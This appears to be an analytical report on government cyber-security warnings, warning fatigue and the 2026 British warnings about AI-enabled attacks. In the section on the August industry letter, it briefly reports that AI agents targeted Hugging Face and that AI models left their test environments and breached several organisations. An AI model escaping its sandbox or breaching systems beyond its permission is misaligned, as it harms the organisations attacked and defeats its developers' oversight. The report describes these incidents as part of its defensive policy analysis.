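Agencies may have been faster or slower than firms before the deadlines existed, so the comparison should be between how much each improved. Suppose that agencies took 40 days to fix a serious fault before the rule and 20 afterwards, while firms went from 50 days to 40. Agencies improved by 20 days, but something else, perhaps the list itself, made firms 10 days faster too, so a fair estimate of the obligation's effect is 10 days. Even this estimate would include the effect of the extra help that agencies get from CISA.

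Data from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* suggest that organisations in general are falling behind in fixing security faults. Qualys, which sells software for managing such faults, analysed over a billion records from 10,000 organisations covering four years. The number of critical faults grew 6.5 times, and the share still open after a week and after a month rose. Organisations may still have been fixing more faults than before. For example, if a firm's faults rise from 100 to 650 and the share still open after a week rises from 50% to 60%, the firm fixes 260 in that week instead of 50.

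Qualys also tracked 52 prominent faults and found that attackers had used half of them before they became public. Warnings about known weaknesses would have come too late to stop those first attacks, but could still protect organisations that the attackers had not yet reached.

CISA has begun to concentrate on fewer faults. In September 2026 it ended its weekly bulletins of new vulnerabilities because AI had caused a flood of bug reports and companies needed help sorting them, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026). A directive from the same year sets federal deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days. According to CISA, the deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether the fault is in the catalogue, whether attackers can exploit it automatically and how much control it gives them. Agencies have until 7 December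 2026 to adopt the new timetable, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

### Ransomware warnings to named organisations

CISA also writes to organisations individually. Under a 2022 law, it began looking for weaknesses that ransomware gangs commonly use and warning the owners of affected systems. In *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates*, CISA says many organisations may not know their network has such a weakness, which fits what the Heartbleed operators told researchers.

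CISA sent 1,754 notices in 2023, the programme's first year, according to Greig's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. Government bodies, including schools, received 641 of them and health organisations 440. In 852 cases (49%), recipients patched the vulnerable system, protected it in another way or took it offline.

That is twice the rate for the exposed Git folders, but CISA reported no comparison group. In the Heartbleed trial, 27% of operators who received no email acted within eight days. If the same share of CISA's recipients would have acted anyway, the notices were responsible for fewer than half of the 852 fixes. The notices could have been responsible for more, because Heartbleed had far more publicity than most of the weaknesses that CISA writes about. CISA could measure the effect by randomly assigning recipients to two waves of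 notices a week apart, though it would have to justify leaving some hospitals exposed for an extra week.

A separate programme, the Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, warns organisations that criminals are already inside their network and preparing to lock or steal their data. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, and that the total had reached 4,300 by August 2025. At most about 1,000 were therefore sent in late 2022 and the first seven months or so of 2025 combined, so the monthly rate probably fell in 2025.

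CISA estimates that the warnings have saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2.1 million each. The estimate depends on how many of the attacks would otherwise have succeeded, which nobody can observe. Still, recipients have a much stronger reason to act on such a warning than on one about an ordinary weakness, because they have an intruder to remove and very little time.

One employee, David Stern, sent all of these warnings. He resigned on 19 December 2025 after the government ordered him to move to a job at the disaster agency in Boston. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it depended on tips from private researchers who trusted Stern personally.

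### Fewer staff to send the warnings

Stern's departure was part of a much larger loss of staff. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's workforce, have left since President Trump returned to office. In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effects of these losses. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee the tracking of software flaws, was also leaving.

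The administration had asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut it by about $300 million (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). The proposed 2027 budget is about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. CISA is hiring again. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance, and the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 posts (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*).

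The cuts probably hurt work that needs a person more than they hurt automated scanning. In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to operators of critical infrastructure, calling them redundant. James Lewis, a researcher who worked on earlier American cyber policy, told McKay about small water utilities with about 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". An email can identify the vulnerable machine, but that employee may still need someone to help him fix it.

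### Britain's Early Warning service

The NCSC's Early Warning service avoids some of the delivery problems the researchers faced, because organisations that ask for its warnings have supplied a working address and expect to hear from the NCSC. The NCSC matches their details against feeds of information about attacks and weaknesses, some of which are not available elsewhere. It then emails them tailored alerts, according to Jerroms' *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026).

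Registration also limits the service to organisations that already take an interest. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports figures of 13,178 members and 316,343 alerts from the NCSC's 2025 annual review. That is an average of 24 alerts per member. Even if every member were a business, they would make up less than 1% of British businesses with employees. The Cyber Resilience Pledge commits companies to register, but its 230 or so signatories would add less than 2% to the membership even if none were already members.

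The figures count alerts sent and do not show how many members fixed anything. The NCSC could test how well alerts work more easily than the university researchers, by varying their wording, detail or timing at random among its members and scanning for the weakness afterwards. The results would apply to organisations that had chosen to register, and others would probably respond less.

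## Whether repeated warnings cause fatigue

Officials often worry about warning fatigue, in which people stop responding because warnings keep coming. Members of the NCSC's Early Warning service receive its alerts on top of any messages from suppliers, regulators and their own security software. Fatigue can arise in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four mechanisms with one name

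In the cry-wolf effect, people stop believing warnings because no harm followed earlier ones. In overload, they may believe every warning but receive more than they can deal with. Habituation is a loss of attention to something familiar, as when someone who lives beside a railway no longer notices the trains. Futility is people's sense that nothing they do will help. People who feel this may follow every warning closely, worry a great deal and still do nothing.

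| Mechanism | Response should fall most when | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | A large share of past warnings came to nothing, even if there were few of them | Fewer false alarms, or a statement of how likely the harm is |
| Overload | The total number of messages from all senders is high, even if all are accurate | Fewer messages, in order of urgency |
| Habituation | The same message keeps appearing in the same form | A changed message, or a break |
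| Futility | Warnings are alarming but offer no affordable remedy | Simple steps, money or practical help |

All four look the same to the sender, who sees only that fewer people respond. The wrong remedy can do harm. Sending fewer warnings would help an overloaded IT manager, but it would give a firm that cannot afford the repair less time to find the money.

### False alarms and tornadoes

Tornado warnings suit research on the cry-wolf effect because false alarms are common and easy to count. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms, is about three-quarters nationally.

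Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ from the average), there were 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Casualty records do not depend on anyone's memory, but they do not show what people did when the warning came, so it is an inference that residents had stopped taking shelter.

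*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on telephone interviews with 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, each held within about a month of the event. The odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado, was 10 percentage points higher. If 70% of people acted in one county, for example, about 66% would act in a county with a ratio 10 points higher.

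Yet residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio in most areas was over 50%. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted, which counts against the cry-wolf effect because that effect is supposed to depend on what people believe about past warnings.

The study's design could also have produced the result without anyone discounting a warning. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so the ratio had at most 17 values, and any other difference between those places could be responsible. The researchers also counted the year of the event in each county's ratio. In Tulsa and Denver the event was itself a false alarm, which would have raised the ratio there, and residents would also have seen fewer signs of danger to make them take shelter. Trainor and colleagues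 urged caution in interpreting the result.

In *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 south-eastern US states in 2016 and compared their answers with county records of tornado warnings. Neither the false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice more false alarms.

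| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | National casualty records | Telephone interviews | Online surveys |
| Period | 1986–2004 | 2008–2010 | 2016 |
| Measure of response | Deaths and injuries | Action in an event within about the past month | Action that people remembered taking |
| Where the ratio was higher | More casualties | Less action | No measurable difference |

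The two sets of interviews disagree by more than sampling error can explain. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of acting fell 18% for each 10-point rise in the ratio. The margins of error in the two analyses by Lim and colleagues rule out falls larger than about 3% and 6%.

Differences in method are a better explanation. People may misremember an old tornado, or remember themselves as more careful than they were. The county records in the south-eastern study were also a rough guide to what residents had experienced. Each county had about 13 warnings over five years, and about 30% of respondents lived in a county where every warning had been a false alarm. A false-alarm ratio calculated from so few warnings depends heavily on chance, which tends to hide a real effect.

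Residents and forecasters also mean different things by a false alarm. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable forecast that did not come true, 35% as a warning without good cause, and 7% as a siren test or malfunction. Someone who saw the next town's damage on television may consider a warning accurate even though official records count it as false.

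The reasons people gave for not acting mostly concern a different step between warning and action, which is deciding whether the warning applies to them. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 1,341 people said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 868 said experience had told them they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. People could choose more than one reason. The 868 may include some who had learned from false alarms.

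Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. The simplest way to cut false alarms is to warn less often, but that can mean missing more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Between 2011 and 2015 the false alarm ratio fell only from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes preceded by a warning fell from 75% to 58%.

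### The colour-coded terrorism alert

The American government kept a terrorism alert in force for nine years, whereas a tornado warning lasts less than an hour. The Homeland Security Advisory System, announced in March 2002, had five levels from green (low risk) to red (severe risk). In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen counted eight rises to orange, the second-highest level, by the middle of 2007. The level never fell below yellow, the middle level, in that time.

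Most people knew about the alert but did little in response. In polls taken in 2003 and early 2004, within two years of the system's launch, 73% of people could name the current level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. Fatigue would mean that the response fell over time, but it had been small from the start.

Cities and states responded at first. During the first orange alert, in September 2002, Phoenix put its police officers on 12-hour shifts, but it took no such measures for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first orange alert but left it at yellow for the next ones because the federal government had given no specific information. These are among the few documented cases of organisations responding less as warnings continued.

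Even so, these cases are not clear evidence of fatigue. Extra police shifts cost money, and federal funding covered only part of the cost, and only in some places. Shapiro and Cohen blamed vague information and lost trust. In February 2003, an official told the press that the government had lowered the alert level so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought the increases were at least partly politically motivated. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* adds that different agencies often made inconsistent statements about the same threat. A police chief who expects an alert to contain nothing useful may be judging the sender on past experience rather than suffering from fatigue.

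The cry-wolf effect is also harder to study with security alerts than with tornado warnings. Everyone can see when a tornado does not come, but an alert may deter an attacker, and then nobody can tell a false alarm from a successful warning.

A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the alerts had worked reasonably well for institutions such as fire and police departments but poorly for the public, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). One likely reason is that the institutions had written plans for each level. Members complained that the level went up more easily than it came down, and said "the escalators need to run both ways," according to Security Debrief, a website that reprinted the main findings. They wanted narrower alerts with steps that people could take, and they wanted any raised alert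 to lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. These were the judgements of experienced officials and outside experts, who had no measurements of how the public's attention had changed.

Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, abolished the colour-coded threat levels in April 2011. By then the level had been orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years, according to The Washington Times (2011). She said the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics". Its replacement has two levels, and the White House promised in *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) that it would give more detailed information. Each alert carries an end date, according to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. CISA's Shields Up alert had no end date.

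The new system then issued no alerts for four years, as Grossman (2015) found in a student thesis at Stanford University. Officials may have set a sensible threshold, or they may have become too reluctant to warn.

### Too many messages and too many decisions

The best-known work on fatigue in computer security comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes interviews in which most participants felt overwhelmed by security demands. One said that people "get weary from being bombarded". The researchers had not set out to study fatigue but noticed it throughout the answers.

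In 2016, NIST published results from interviews about security fatigue. There were 40 interviews, according to CyberScoop, and they took place between January and March 2011 in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, according to *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016). They show what some people felt 15 years ago, but not how common the fatigue was or whether it made people less secure, because the researchers did not measure behaviour or compare tired users with others.

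The interviews are also mostly about the work of staying secure, not about warnings. People complained about passwords, PINs and locked accounts, and one of the researchers said workers who had once needed a single password now had 25 or 30. NIST recommended reducing the number of security decisions users have to make, making the right choice simple, and keeping choices consistent.

Some answers fit explanations other than fatigue. Some participants felt that trying to protect their data was futile when large organisations kept falling victim to attacks. Others thought they were not important enough to be targets, or that security was their bank's job. They had decided that the warnings were meant for somebody else, and people who were not fatigued might decide the same.

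Security staff can be overloaded without feeling weary. Suppose a company's monitoring software produces 500 alerts a day, of which five are real attacks. Two analysts each spend six hours a day on alerts and need 10 minutes per alert, so together they can check 72 a day. If they choose at random, they will find fewer than one of the five attacks a day on average. If better software removed 400 of the false alerts, the same analysts would find between three and four.

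Analysts also come to expect false alerts. Lim and colleagues cite laboratory work by the psychologist James Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought a real problem was. If 1% of alerts are real, an analyst has good reason to treat the next one as false. Security teams therefore tend to experience overload and the cry-wolf effect together, and filtering out false alerts should reduce both.

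Real incidents rarely show which mechanism was responsible. When intruders stole about 40 million customers' card details from the American retailer Target in 2013, the company's security software flagged their activity, but the staff who reviewed it decided it needed no immediate follow-up. The case is a common example of alert fatigue, but the staff may simply have misjudged what they saw. CISA decided to end its weekly bulletins, which suggests it takes overload seriously.

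### Fatigue during COVID-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions influenced government policy. By 16 March 2020, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking their government for evidence of such "behavioural fatigue", but the government produced none. Harvey's *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) reviewed the research and concluded that it was too weak to constrain policy. The idea had helped delay the lockdown, and Harvey noted that modellers blamed the delay for at least 20,000 deaths.

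Later research found something that can fairly be called fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* presents a questionnaire that measures weariness with following health advice and keeping informed, and results from 34,582 responses in Denmark and Germany. People with higher scores reported following the advice less. In an online experiment with 1,584 people, participants whom the researchers made less motivated had weaker intentions to follow the advice. The experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, but because participants were assigned at random, the result can't be explained by careless people describing themselves as tired.

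Harvey's conclusion is consistent with this finding. Ministers had no good evidence in March 2020 for predicting how soon people would tire, but people could still have tired over the following two years.

*Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* compares surveys of 765 people in Hong Kong in March 2020 and 651 people that December. Mask wearing and hand washing stayed common while social distancing fell, even though COVID-19 cases and deaths were rising. If people had grown tired of the warnings, they should have followed all the advice less. The effort each behaviour takes explains the difference better, since washing hands takes almost none and staying away from friends becomes harder each month.

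*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people's acceptance of a lockdown depended much more on how long it would last than on how strict it was. In American surveys, support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then stayed level until November, which does not look like steadily growing fatigue.

People may also have stopped taking precautions because they needed them less. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women*, a Swedish study, reports that women followed the advice less as the pandemic went on, and suggests vaccination as a possible reason. The same women wore masks more often, although Sweden did not officially recommend masks.

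Trust in other people seems to have slowed the decline in physical distancing. *Trust in the U.S. Government and Its Health Agencies* reports research by Petherick and colleagues that linked this trust to how well distancing held up over the months. People may find it easier to continue if they believe strangers are doing the same.

### Fatigue as an assumption

Officials often see a weak response and infer fatigue. In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues collected news articles in which forecasters and journalists blamed or feared public complacency, and noted that researchers had rarely checked whether people were complacent. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on 22 January 2017. Forecasters had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the south of the state that day, so people could have grown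 tired of them.

The survivors had followed the threat, judged it and responded as it changed. Many had nowhere safe to go. Most of the dead had lived in two mobile home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. A family that stays in its mobile home for lack of shelter looks to a forecaster like one that has ignored the warning.

The interviews have a selection effect, because people who ignored the warnings may have been among the dead. They still show that people who pay attention to warnings can respond weakly because they lack a good option. Firms can be in the same position if they read every alert but cannot replace an old system.

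Fatigue might also explain the fall in American concern about Y2K, the failure of a second reminder to produce more fixes in the German notification trial, and British managers' view that officials had overstated the 2009 pandemic. But each has another plausible explanation.

### What fatigue would mean in an organisation

Almost all this evidence is about individuals who decide for themselves or their families. In an organisation, the people who handle warnings can tire of them, and the effect on its response could be weaker or stronger than in a household. Staff turnover may undo habituation, because a new security manager has not seen last year's alerts. Written procedures can also keep the response to the twentieth alert the same as to the first, provided staff still follow them. But one tired IT manager who stops passing warnings on can leave every director uninformed.

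Organisational fatigue can be defined as a fall in the share of relevant, equally serious warnings that an organisation checks or acts on, caused by the number or track record of earlier warnings. The early signs would be staff taking longer to check whether an alert applied to them, managers passing fewer alerts to directors, and boards dropping the subject from their agendas.

A fall in the share of warnings a firm acts on does not necessarily show fatigue, because the warnings may not be equally serious. Suppose that a firm acts on 45 of 50 relevant warnings in its first year and 60 of 150 in its third. Its rate has dropped from 90% to 40%, even though it acted on more warnings. If 20 warnings were serious in each year and the firm acted on all of them, it has become more selective, which the senders should welcome. If it acted on all 20 in the first year but only 12 in the third, it has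 a problem.

A shrinking budget, the loss of a skilled employee or a backlog of difficult repairs could also cause that problem. Phoenix and Utah fit the first half of the definition, since they responded less to later alerts, but nobody can say whether the number of earlier alerts caused this. DSIT's yearly survey can't be used to find out either, because it does not record how many warnings each firm has received.

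### A test that could detect it

A randomised trial of Early Warning alerts could also detect fatigue, if the NCSC varied the number and style of its routine messages. Every member would still get urgent alerts. After six months, the NCSC would send the same direct notification to every member with a particular weakness, then scan two weeks later to see who had fixed it.

| Group | Routine messages | What the result would suggest |
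|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One a month | – |
| Frequent | Four a month in the same format | Fewer fixes than the comparison group: overload or habituation |
| Frequent and varied | Four a month in changing formats | More fixes than the frequent group: habituation |
| Follow-up | One a month, plus a truthful note when a threat came to nothing | Fewer fixes than the comparison group: cry-wolf effect |
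| Help | One a month, plus an offer of free technical help | More fixes than the comparison group: futility or a lack of means |

The follow-up group would also test the advice of the 2009 task force, which thought that telling people what had happened to a threat would restore their confidence. These updates might instead remind people how often nothing happens.

If 40% of the comparison group fixed the weakness, the test would need about 1,470 affected members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 350 in each to detect a 10-point one. Only some of Early Warning's 13,000 or so members would share any one weakness, so the NCSC would probably have to combine results from several weaknesses or settle for detecting only large effects.

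A study of warning fatigue would also have to count members who left the service or stopped opening its emails. They are the most likely to be fatigued, so comparing only those who stayed would hide the effect.

A second notification could be sent after three months without routine messages. Overloaded members should respond better almost at once, because they would have fewer messages to handle. Members who had stopped believing the warnings should recover more slowly, because a quiet period would not change the fact that earlier threats came to nothing.

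## Warnings to businesses about AI-enabled cyber attacks, 2026

Between April and November 2026, British businesses received at least five public warnings about attackers using frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. In October 2025, ministers had written to the heads of the largest companies about cyber attacks in general. The 2026 warnings mostly went to a wider audience, and the senders claimed that AI would soon make attacks faster and more common.

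| Date | Sender | Audience | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Two British ministers | All business leaders | AI is quickly getting better at attacks, so get the basics right |
| 21 April | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Operators of essential services that it regulates | Assess the risk from frontier AI and follow official guidance |
| 22 June | Cyber agencies of five countries | Senior leaders | Big changes are months away, and familiar actions are now urgent |
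| 27 August | OpenAI and more than 100 other companies | Organisations, security firms, governments and AI companies | There is little time left, so give defenders AI and money |
| 3 November | NCSC | UK organisations | An unprecedented rise in incidents may come within months |

### The April letters

In early April the American company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. In the same week it formed a partnership with Apple, Google and Microsoft to counter AI-driven attacks (Clarke, 2026, *Project Glasswing*). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyber attack than any model it had tested before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

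The ministers added that the abilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. That is an eightfold increase over a year, up from nearly threefold. They did not explain what AISI had measured. An eightfold improvement in a test also does not make an attack on a particular firm eight times as likely.

The ministers asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, get Cyber Essentials certification, and sign up to the NCSC's Early Warning service. Ministers had made almost the same requests in October, and Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the right steps were "the same cyber hygiene measures" as for ordinary attacks. They added a free NCSC toolkit for small firms. In October, ministers had also asked recipients to confirm receipt, but Kendall and Jarvis did not, so they had no direct way to tell who had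 read their letter.

Six days later, Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, which already have legal security duties. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter from the regulator's infrastructure director, told them to assess the risks from frontier AI and act on them. It was about a page long, but it put more pressure on its recipients than the ministers' letter did, because it said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress.

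In describing AISI's result, Black wrote that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". She may have been describing a narrower ability, and she also called the result a clear escalation. But an executive who received both letters could not have told from them how big the change was.

### The June statement and the August letter

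In June Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On 22 June he and the heads of the other agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement. The American signatories were CISA and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems.

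Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They recommended five actions, which they described as "not new, but are now urgent":

- Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
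- Limit who can access important systems.
- Prepare for incidents, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, which the British ministers had not asked firms to do in April.

The August warning came from industry, in OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its first signatories included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the list had grown to more than 150 organisations when TechInformed published *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The signatories wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an incident that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. They also asked governments to fund defence and AI companies to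 give defenders access to their models. The letter set no deadlines, targets or sums of money.

Some of the signatories had recent experience of the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's AI agents had targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and also signed the letter. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that AI models had left their test environments and breached several organisations. These breaches were better evidence than a laboratory test that AI could break into real systems. But they began with the developers' own models, so they do not show how soon criminals could do the same.

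### A forecast of more attacks

On 3 November Horne launched the NCSC's annual review and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said the danger was that attackers could now use AI to find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, though AI had not created new ways to attack. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

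Officials based the forecast mainly on the number of flaws that people were finding. Horne said major technology suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. However, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

There are several possible reasons. Suppliers and security researchers may have had the best AI tools first, in which case attackers could catch up. Updates may have closed many of the flaws before anyone could use them. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The first explanation supports the NCSC's forecast, while the second suggests that the warnings and the updates were working. Published incident figures do not show which is right.

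The lack of a rise in attacks does not prove the June statement wrong, because the agencies had forecast a change in what AI could do, and the surge in newly found flaws partly reflects such a change. But a company director who read "not years, it is months" probably expected attacks. By November more than four months had passed, and the NCSC was again talking about the coming months. If attacks remain at their usual level through 2027, some directors may discount the next warning, a cry-wolf effect.

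The NCSC's own incident figures make the forecast harder to judge. The table combines the figures in Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, with the previous year's from *UK*, an Infosecurity Magazine news report on the 2025 review.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks or incidents | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | –21% |
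| Nationally significant | 204 | 80 | –61% |

Nationally significant incidents seriously disrupt essential services or affect national security. The 2025 total averages about four a week. In April 2026 Horne said the rate was still about four a week and had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate the NCSC would have counted more than 130 by then, but its total for the whole year was 80. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne may have been quoting the previous year's average.

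Nationally significant incidents rose by 130%, from 89 in 2024 to 204 in 2025. A rise from 80 to 185 would be a larger percentage increase, and so unprecedented, but the total would still be lower than in 2025. Horne's forecast may have covered all incidents, not only the most serious ones. If the NCSC published the number it expects, the date, and the rules for counting, people could check its forecast, and a correct one would strengthen its next warning.

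### New danger, familiar advice

Much of the evidence supports giving the same advice as before. In the year to August 2026, most successful attacks still used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords, or tricks that fooled staff. Constantin reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. Even attackers linked to foreign states often exploited flaws for which an update already existed. The NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than attackers' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If AI mostly helps attackers find weaknesses that organisations have left unfixed, fixing them should help against AI-enabled attacks too.

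A firm can also follow familiar advice without understanding AI, its IT supplier already knows what Cyber Essentials requires, and the government does not have to persuade people to learn new rules. People in NIST's interviews on security fatigue were already overwhelmed by the number of security decisions they had to make.

The main argument against repeating the advice is that firms that ignored it before may see no reason to change their minds. Six months before the ministers' letter about AI, the law firm Slaughter and May titled its note on the NCSC's 2025 review *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences*. A director who received the same three requests twice in that time may reasonably conclude that little has changed.

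To overcome this, a warning has to show that the danger to the recipient has grown enough to make the advice worth following. Suppose basic controls cost a firm £3,000 a year and prevent half of the serious attacks on it. DCMS cites an estimate that a significant attack costs £195,000 on average, so the controls would pay for themselves if the firm's yearly chance of such an attack were above about 3%. A firm that puts its chance at 1% has reason to do nothing, but if AI raised the chance to 4%, it should act. Most small firms would lose much less than £195,000, so their threshold would be higher. The April letter contained a figure for how fast AI models were improving but none for how much more likely an attack had become, which this firm would need to know.

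The advice also has limits, because basic controls protect best against known flaws and the agencies expected AI to help attackers find unknown ones. Attackers can exploit such flaws before an update exists. This is why the June statement included advice to disconnect unnecessary systems and contain breaches quickly, which helps even when an attacker has a new way in.

Some of the familiar advice is also expensive to follow. The ministers said Cyber Essentials was "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses, but dealing with unsupported systems, as the agencies asked, can mean buying new computers, machinery or software. Horne blamed decades of "tech on the cheap" for the weaknesses that AI was exposing. A small firm may agree with him but be unable to afford to replace its old system.

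Keeping up with updates will take more work too. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a wave of updates to fix decades of neglected problems. The work may not grow as fast as the number of flaws, since an update that fixes 300 takes no longer to install than one that fixes three. But each update can break something, and firms will have less time to test it before attackers learn what it fixes.

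AI could also help governments send better warnings. In Project DROMOS, a trial planned to last four weeks, the government used frontier AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The Budget set aside £70 million for a new NCSC centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. If the centre tells each owner what it finds, it will be sending direct notifications, which raised repair rates in most of the randomised trials. In those trials, many emails never reached anyone who could fix the fault, so the centre will also need good contact details.

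As well as warning businesses, the government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. Liability would put pressure on suppliers, who can fix a flaw for all their customers at once.

### What firms did after April

DSIT's 2025/26 survey cannot show the effect of any of the AI warnings, because its interviews ended in December 2025. The next survey may not show it either. Firms have since seen ministers' letters, breaches in the news, the Cyber Resilience Pledge and a discount on Cyber Essentials, and a yearly survey cannot easily separate their effects.

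Certificates are the best measure so far because they do not rely on firms' memories. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) republishes the government's quarterly counts. CyberSmart has an interest in the scheme and was a founding signatory of the pledge, but the counts are official. The table covers basic certificates.

| Quarter | All certificates | Change on a year earlier | First-time certificates | Change on a year earlier |
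|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 9,967 | +15% | 2,470 | +7% |
| July–September 2025 | 10,786 | +23% | 3,037 | +40% |
| October–December 2025 | 11,383 | +16% | 2,907 | +19% |
| January–March 2026 | 12,336 | +23% | 3,271 | +30% |
| April–June 2026 | 11,642 | +17% | 3,187 | +29% |

The April letter had no visible effect on certificates by the end of June. First-time certificates grew at about the same rate as in the previous quarter, and the total fell slightly from that quarter. If one in 1,000 British businesses with employees had certified for the first time because of the letter, there would have been about 1,400 extra certificates, and year-on-year growth would have been far higher than 29%. The effect over those 11 weeks was therefore much smaller than one in 1,000.

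Some firms may have needed longer than 11 weeks, particularly if they had to replace equipment first. Others may have installed updates or limited staff access without paying for a certificate. The government also asks applicants their main reason for certifying. A firm that had acted on the letter would probably say it wanted to improve its security in general. In April to June, 30% of applicants gave that reason, down from 32% a year earlier.

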